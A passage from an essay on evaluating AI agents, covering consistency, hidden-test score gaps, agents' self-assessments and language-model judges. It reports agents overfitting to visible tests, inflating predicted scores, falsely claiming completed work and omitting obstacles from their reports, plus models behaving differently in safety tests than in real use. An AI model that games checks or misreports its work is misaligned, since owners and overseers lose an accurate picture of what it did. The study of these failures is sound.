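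The study used one scaffold for each benchmark. It also set the models' temperature, which controls the randomness of word choice, to zero where possible. Agents may be less consistent at the settings businesses normally use. The study also predates GPT-6 and Claude Fable 5.2, so it provides little evidence about the best agents of late 2026.

### When conditions change

Rabanser and colleagues measured robustness by how much of its accuracy each agent kept when conditions changed. They made tools fail 20% of the time, changed the format of data, and reworded the instructions without changing their meaning. Most agents handled failing tools and new formats well, but they varied a lot in how they handled rewording.

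A model's sensitivity to wording matters to a business because customers phrase the same request differently. One might write "cancel my subscription" and another "end my plan". On τ-bench, GPT-5.2 kept 87% of its accuracy when the instructions were reworded, and GPT-5.5 kept all of it, so some of this weakness may already be disappearing.

The severity of failures matters as well as their frequency. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) notes that most agent failures are harmless but a few are catastrophic. On τ-bench, the newest models broke the rules much less often than older ones, but the most common violation was still charging or refunding the wrong amount. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent with a 90% success rate could be a useful assistant to someone who checks its work, but unacceptable if it acts alone.

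### Cases the agent couldn't see

A business can avoid some of this inconsistency by having an agent write a payroll program once, instead of doing the payroll itself every month. An ordinary program does the same calculations each time. But new cases will come up, such as an employee who leaves halfway through a month, and the program may get those wrong however well it handled the examples.

Researchers can test for this by holding back some cases. Princeton's *AI Agents That Matter*, an earlier study from the same group, found that most of the agent benchmarks it examined lacked a suitable set of held-back cases. Cole, Dimakis and colleagues (2026) built *OWE-Bench* to measure how much difference such cases make. It has 26 engineering tasks, such as speeding up a database, designing an electric aircraft or turning a drawing into a 3D model. An agent has 4 to 18 hours for each task. It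 can test its work on the cases provided, but its official score comes from hidden ones.

Fourteen models attempted each task eight times. On the 21 tasks where Cole and colleagues could score the visible and hidden cases in the same way, the models scored an average of 18 points lower on the hidden cases. Of the models scored this way, the three strongest would have got 64 on the visible cases but got 48 on the hidden ones.

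After each run, Cole and colleagues gave the model a log of its work and asked it to predict both scores. On average, the models predicted a gap of 5.5 points, much smaller than the actual gap.

One reason for the gap is that an agent tests each change on the provided cases and keeps it if the score goes up, even if the change helps only with those cases. GPT-6.1 Sol had to speed up MicroPython, a small version of Python, but it sped up the practice programs instead of the software that runs them. In a task involving drawings of machine parts, Gemini 4 Argon's best attempt rebuilt both example parts perfectly but scored 0.14 and 0 out of 1 on two hidden parts of the same kinds, because it missed details that the examples didn't have.

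If the hidden cases resemble the visible ones, a change that suits one set will often suit the other. If they test something new, the agent has had no feedback on it, and a perfect visible score reveals nothing about whether the work will cope. The average gaps fit this explanation:

| Cases | Average gap |
|---|---|
| Provided and hidden cases chosen in the same way | 10.6 points |
| Provided cases come with their answers | 20.9 points |
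| Hidden cases deliberately different | 23.8 points |

However, the 23.8 depends heavily on two tasks. One asked for a way to detect worn bearings from their vibrations, including on unfamiliar machines, and the other asked for a way to fill gaps in satellite images of new regions. Visible scores on these tasks were 67 to 70 points too high. Without these two tasks, the average for deliberately different cases falls to 9.0. A hidden case can evidently differ from the examples without causing much trouble, unless it requires something the agent never had to get right.

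Cole and colleagues found that more checking didn't close the gap. On two of the tasks, they gave agents an extra hour to work on finished solutions and told some of them to check every change against the provided cases. Agents given this instruction more often left their work unchanged, but they scored no better. Testing in a browser, which was associated with higher scores on Vibe Code Bench, can reveal a broken button, but an agent that repeats the same checks won't find a case it hasn't thought of.

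The visible scores were still useful for choosing between versions. Picking the attempt with the highest visible score out of eight gave a hidden score 6.4 points higher, on average, than picking one at random. Visible scores also ranked the 14 models in nearly the same order as hidden scores did.

The 18-point gap may be larger than a business would see on ordinary work, because Cole and colleagues kept only tasks that leading agents did badly on. It also can't be subtracted from other benchmark scores as a general correction, because some benchmarks, such as SWE-bench, already hide their tests from the agent. The gap is more relevant to an owner who gives an agent some examples and then tests the resulting product on the same examples. An owner with a year of past payrolls could give the agent nine months and keep back three for testing, including the month with the strangest problem.

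Tests can also understate how well agents behave in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six OpenAI models responded to warnings, restrictions or obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real situations. All six made the right decision less often in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose raised its score, and telling it a false one lowered it. Some models may therefore have failed because they guessed wrongly what the testers wanted. The study covers safety decisions, not the quality of finished work.

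### The agent's own report

A software company can run its own tests on an agent's work, but a salon owner mostly has to rely on the agent's final message, so it matters whether that message is accurate and complete.

In OWE-Bench, all 14 models overestimated their hidden scores, by an average of 21 points. Cole and colleagues also asked each model for a range with an 80% chance of containing its score. The score fell inside the range in only 55% of runs and below it in 44%. In half the runs, the agent had mentioned a risk that its work wouldn't hold up on new cases, but its predictions for those runs were just as inflated as the rest. A warning in an agent's report may therefore be a standard precaution rather than a sign that the work in that run is weak.

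On shorter tasks, agents' confidence is becoming a better guide to whether they succeeded. After each task, Rabanser and colleagues asked the agent how confident it was, then compared its confidence on successes and failures. On τ-bench, GPT-5.2 was more confident about a randomly chosen success than a randomly chosen failure 57% of the time, little better than the 50% expected by chance. For GPT-5.5, the figure was 72%. That would help an owner decide which work to check first, but it isn't reliable enough to let them skip checking the rest. On GAIA, newer models were not noticeably better at distinguishing successes from failures, and some were worse.

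Faulty benchmarks can also make agents look more overconfident than they are. An agent that gives a correct answer with high confidence appears overconfident if the answer key is wrong. When Rabanser and colleagues left out the faulty τ-bench tasks, the agents' stated confidence matched their results much better.

An agent can also encounter a problem and not report it. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, published in November 2026, describes two tests in which the new models failed to mention obstacles to their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. On most of OpenAI's other alignment tests, the new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra. Instructions that OpenAI added to Codex substantially reduced the omissions.

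Such omissions, like the false reports of success in Zapier's office tasks, can leave an owner unaware of a problem. OpenAI's result gives some reason to end a request by asking the agent to list everything it couldn't do, made up or didn't test. The agent may then disclose obstacles it has already met, but it can't report faults it hasn't noticed, which OWE-Bench suggests are common.

### People are inconsistent too

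If an agent gets ten payrolls right 35% of the time, it is hard to know how alarming that is without the same figure for people. Bookkeepers make mistakes too, and most firms of any size have probably had a payroll error. People can also misjudge their own work, as developers in METR's 2025 trial did when estimating AI's effect on their speed. Expert reviewers can disagree as well, as maintainers in a METR study did when they rejected human-written patches that their projects had already merged.

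The agent studies above don't include that figure. Rabanser and colleagues compare models with one another, and Cole and colleagues warn that their scores are not percentages of human ability. Many of OWE-Bench's upper limits are estimates of what is technically possible, so an expert engineer might also fall well short of 100%.

Measuring people's consistency is harder than measuring an agent's. Researchers can restart an agent with no memory of its last attempt, but a bookkeeper who does the same payroll five times will remember it. Researchers would have to give bookkeepers different payrolls of similar difficulty, spread over several months. The bookkeepers and the agents should have the same information, software and opportunity to ask questions. Some of the payrolls should contain a situation that wasn't in the examples, and researchers should record a confidence rating from each bookkeeper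 and agent before showing them the results.

Such a study should also measure how well a second worker catches the first one's mistakes, since businesses often rely on that. GPT-5.5 repeated most of its own failures on τ-bench, so a second copy of the same model may be a poor check. Two bookkeepers might share fewer mistakes, or they might have learned the same wrong rule from the same manual. If bookkeepers also got all ten payrolls right only about a third of the time, the agent's 35% would justify checking everyone's payrolls more carefully, but not preferring bookkeepers.

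## Language models as graders in place of tests

Paying experts to grade a benchmark is expensive, so many evaluators use a language model as the judge instead. A model can read reports and charts that no automated test could usefully grade, but evaluators still need to know how closely its grades match those people would give.

### How a model judge works

*Benchmarking AI Performance on End-to-End Data Science Projects* (Hughes and Alexander, 2026) uses a fairly typical judge. Seven models each produced five projects that analysed public data from Toronto and presented the findings in a short paper. Claude Sonnet 4.5 marked the projects on a 45-point rubric with 17 categories, taking one category at a time and seeing only the files relevant to that category. For the charts, it was given the code that drew them and images of the finished pages. It returned a mark and a brief comment, and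 was instructed to give the lower mark if it couldn't decide between two.

Other judges compare the work with a reference, such as a professional's version of the same project. Either way, the evaluator has to choose the threshold score at which work counts as acceptable. The evaluator can then calibrate the judge by adjusting its instructions or the threshold until its verdicts match those of human graders on the same work.

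A judge can also compare what a report claims with what the files contain. In *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), nine agents each carried out and wrote up 15 research projects that scientists had proposed as follow-ups to their own papers. In one case, Claude Fable 5 planned to try four methods at two settings, but its program ran them at only one. Its completion check used the program's list of runs instead of the plan, so it reported that all 41 runs had finished. A grader that reads both the plan and the logs can notice the four missing runs. The judge recorded mismatches between the paper and the code in 90 of the 135 submissions, and false claims of completed work in 68.

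### The Remote Labor Index's judge

The Center for AI Safety tried to replace the Index's human evaluators with an agent acting as a judge. The agent opened the AI's work and the freelancer's in real applications, inspected both as a client might, and decided whether the client would accept the AI's work. The Center calibrated the judge on work by four earlier models, setting a single threshold so that its overall acceptance rate matched the human rate of 3.3%. The Center then ran the judge on two newer models.

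| Work by | People's acceptance rate | Judge's acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|
| Four earlier models | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The language model judge and the human graders assessed the same work, so the differences come from the graders. Of GPT-5.5's 240 projects, the judge accepted about 43 and people accepted 15. If the human verdicts are right, at least about 28 of the judge's acceptances were false passes.

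The judge's ranking of the models was still close to the human ranking, with a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 would be a perfect match.

Calibration had matched only the total number of projects accepted. A judge can accept 3.3% of projects without accepting the same ones people do. People had also accepted only about 30 of the earlier models' projects, which is very few examples to calibrate on.

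The judge also became more lenient towards bad work. On the earlier models, it accepted at most about 3.4% of the bad projects, since it accepted only about 3.3% of all projects. At that rate, it would have accepted at most 9.4% of GPT-5.5's projects, even if it had accepted every good one. It accepted 17.9%, so it must have accepted at least 12.4% of the bad ones. The same calculation for Opus 4.8 gives at least 11.4%.

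The Center's explanation is that judging this work takes the same computer skills as doing it, so the judge has much the same limitations as the agents it grades. In its example, GPT-5.5's floor-plan project, the attractive picture came from an image generator instead of the crude 3D model. When earlier models' work looked bad, a judge could reject it without opening the 3D file. Newer models' work more often looks good but has faults elsewhere, so a threshold that suited the earlier work is no longer suitable.

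Human evaluators also make mistakes. In the original study, they spent an average of 11.4 minutes on each verdict, and Mazeika and colleagues expected them to agree less often as AI work became more complex. Some of the 28 projects may have been good work that evaluators rejected too quickly. I doubt this explains most of the gap, because an evaluator who checks quickly is more likely to miss a hidden fault than to see one that isn't there.

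### Closer agreement on other work

Automated grading has matched people better elsewhere, although each comparison has a weakness.

Hughes and Alexander calibrated their judge, Claude, on 40 student projects that two experts had marked. Claude's total marks came within 10% of the experts', but the final check included the projects they had used to adjust the judge, which makes the result look better than it would on new work. GPT-5.2 also marked the 40 projects. Its marks had a correlation of 0.85 with Claude's, but it averaged 20.3 out of 45 while Claude averaged 25.4. If "within 10%" means within a tenth of the experts' mark, these averages are too far apart for both judges to have achieved it.

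Hughes and Alexander then used the judge on projects by AI models. Students and models may make different kinds of mistakes, so switching from students' work to models' work is a bigger change than switching from one model to another, which was enough to make the Index's judge less reliable.

OpenAI's automated grader for GDPval had 65.7% agreement with human experts, who had 70.8% agreement with each other. Patwardhan and colleagues calculate agreement by scoring each verdict as 1 if the AI's work wins, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if it loses, then subtracting the difference between two scores from 1. Two graders who chose at random among the three verdicts would average about 56% agreement. The automated grader's five-point shortfall is therefore about a third of the experts' margin over chance.

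The grader was based on GPT-5 and did worse at grading work by OpenAI's more capable models, perhaps because models tend to favour their own output. Patwardhan and colleagues also left out 12 of the 220 tasks because the grader couldn't grade them reliably. Some required internet access, and others involved sounds or programming languages that it couldn't handle.

How often a judge agrees with people is a poor guide to whether its overall score is right. If the Index's judge accepted all 15 of the GPT-5.5 projects that people judged good, it agreed with people on 88% of the projects, far more than GDPval's grader did, but still gave the model nearly three times the score that people did.

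*Into the Unknown* compares its judge, GPT-6 Astra, with the scientists who proposed the research. Before seeing any AI-written papers, the scientists described what a successful follow-up would need, and a model turned their descriptions into a rubric, which they corrected. Each scientist then read three AI-written follow-ups to their own paper without knowing which model wrote which. The study split the scientists' comments into separate criticisms and checked whether the rubric covered each one and, if so, whether the judge agreed.

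| What the scientists assessed | Criticisms | Covered by the rubric | Judge agreed, if covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the work met its goal | 41 | 100% | 100% |
| Major weaknesses a reviewer would raise | 133 | 97% | 80% |
| Scientific quality and impact | 73 | 89% | 69% |

The judge did best on the question the rubric was written to answer. In one disagreement, a scientist complained that a paper summarized earlier work without explaining how it had motivated the new method. The judge rated this part as substantive because the paper compared its method with several others. Both were right about what the paper contained, but its list of comparisons was not the argument the scientist wanted.

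This comparison starts from the scientists' criticisms, so it can reveal faults the judge missed but not good work the judge wrongly failed. It also can't show whether the judge would pass a paper that met every condition, because none of the 135 submissions did.

Some evaluators check a model's grading only against another model's. In *JobBench*, Li, Feng and colleagues (2026) graded office tasks with Grok 4.1 Fast after finding that its scores were within 0.7 points of those from Claude Opus 4.5. This cut the cost of grading a full run from about $40 to $2. The similar scores show that the cheaper model can replace the more expensive one as a judge, but both could be equally wrong about what a client would accept.

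### Testing the grader with bad work

An evaluator can also submit work of known quality and see what the judge does with it. Shahidi, Poon and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Factory*, describe a system at Meta that builds coding benchmarks from the company's own past code changes. Where a change came without usable tests, GPT-5.5 compares the agent's patch with the one Meta's programmers merged and scores it from 0 to 100. The researchers gave this judge five kinds of patch for 142 tasks:

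| Patch | Share the judge passed |
|---|---|
| The patch that programmers had merged | 100% |
| A patch that only added a comment | 0% |
| A patch for a different task | 0% |
| Padding of the same length as the real patch | 0% |
| The changes to only half of the files | 8–28% |

The half-finished patches are the most informative, because they contain real work and could look complete. The other bad patches are much easier to reject than an attractive picture with a crude 3D model behind it. A similar check of the Index's judge would include some fakes like that picture.

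Shahidi and colleagues also deliberately broke the grader. One broken version read only the agent's account of its work, not the code. It passed 90–96% of the work, compared with 64–73% for the real grader, but its average scores still ranked the stronger models above the weaker ones. The system rejected this version because its pass rates were implausibly high. If the researchers had checked only the ranking, they would have missed the problem.

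Three engineers then reviewed 58 of the real grader's verdicts and judged 40 correct, 13 arguable and five wrong. In all five wrong verdicts, the grader failed work that should have passed. The task descriptions had left out details that were in the merged patch, and the grader penalized agents for not guessing them, just as overly strict tests do. The engineers could see the grader's reasoning, which may have made them more likely to agree with it.

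Repeating the grading can reveal unstable verdicts. When Lee, Kim and colleagues had two language models grade 52 submissions four times each, GPT-6 Astra gave 86.5% of them the same overall grade every time, and Claude Opus 5.5 gave 57.7%. Claude was more consistent on individual rubric items, but a submission had to pass every item, so a different verdict on one item could change the overall grade.

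### Ranking models and estimating acceptance

Language model judges seem much better at ranking models than at estimating how much of the models' work people would accept. When Shahidi and colleagues replaced GPT-5.5 with Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge on two related benchmarks, the agents ranked in the same order, but their scores rose by about 11.5 points.

A little algebra shows why. Suppose people would accept a share θ of a model's work. If the judge wrongly accepts a share *a* of the bad work and wrongly rejects a share *r* of the good work, then:

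judge's acceptance rate = (1 − r)θ + a(1 − θ)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a judge that accepts 30% of bad work and rejects 10% of good work. If 10% of a model's work is good, this judge accepts 36% of the work. If 90% is good, it accepts 84%. The judge overstates the share of good work when that share is below 75% and understates it when the share is above 75%, but a better model always gets a higher score.

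A language model judge can be relied on to rank other models correctly only if it makes the same errors with each of them. Suppose people would accept 40% of one model's work and 35% of another's, but the second model's bad work looks more convincing. If the judge rejects 10% of the good work from each, but accepts 30% of the first model's bad work and 40% of the second's, it accepts 54% of the first model's work overall and 57.5% of the second's, so the worse model ranks higher. Lee, Zeng and colleagues found that uncorrected judge verdicts sometimes put models in the wrong order on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers.

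A business choosing between two agents could therefore reasonably start with a judge's ranking, especially if the gap is large and the judge comes from a different company than the agents do. But it shouldn't use the judge's acceptance rate to decide whether it can stop checking the agent's work.

### Correcting the score with a human sample

People have to grade some of the work to estimate the acceptance rate. Three evaluators would need a total of about 137 hours per model to grade all 240 of the Index's projects, at the original study's average of 11.4 minutes per evaluation. GDPval's expert reviews cost an average of $86 each in wages, so a sample of 100 tasks would cost $8,600 with one expert per task. Hughes and Alexander's judge cost about 50 cents per project.

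A method called prediction-powered inference combines a small human-graded sample with a large automatic one. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives a simple version:

corrected rate = judge's rate on the large sample − judge's average error on the human-graded sample

The error is 1 for a false pass, −1 for a false fail and 0 if the judge and the person agree.

Suppose a language model judge grades 2,000 pieces of an agent's work and accepts 40%. People and the judge also grade another 100 pieces, chosen at random from the same kind of work. The judge wrongly accepts 12 of these and wrongly rejects two, so it overstates the acceptance rate by (12 − 2)/100, or 10 percentage points. The corrected acceptance rate is 40 − 10 = 30%.

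The 95% margin of error is about 7.4 points. If people accepted 28 of the 100 pieces and the business ignored the judge, its estimate would be 28%, with a margin of 8.8 points. Without the judge, people would have to grade about 40 more pieces to reduce the margin to 7.4 points, so using the judge would save roughly $3,600 at GDPval's rates.

A less accurate judge may save nothing. If it had wrongly accepted 20 pieces and wrongly rejected five, the margin would be 9.6 points, and the business would be better off using the human verdicts alone. The same would be true of the Index's judge, because it made so many errors on GPT-5.5's work. Lee, Zeng and colleagues used a different correction and found that none of seven judges was accurate enough to beat human grading alone on Chatbot Arena, though GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark. The method should become more useful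 as judges improve.

*Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) points out that having the model judge more work makes the corrected estimate more precise without adding bias. But the sample that people grade has to represent the work being evaluated. The correction that Lee, Zeng and colleagues recommend still works if the new batch contains more good work than the old one, provided the judge's error rates stay the same. Those error rates more than tripled on the Index, so people would have to grade a fresh sample for each new model.

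When a judge's mistakes are mostly false passes, people can save time by reviewing mainly the work it accepts. For GPT-5.5, that would have meant reviewing the 43 Index projects that the judge accepted, plus perhaps 50 of the 197 it rejected, to estimate how much good work it was missing. With three evaluators per project, this would have taken about 53 hours instead of 137.
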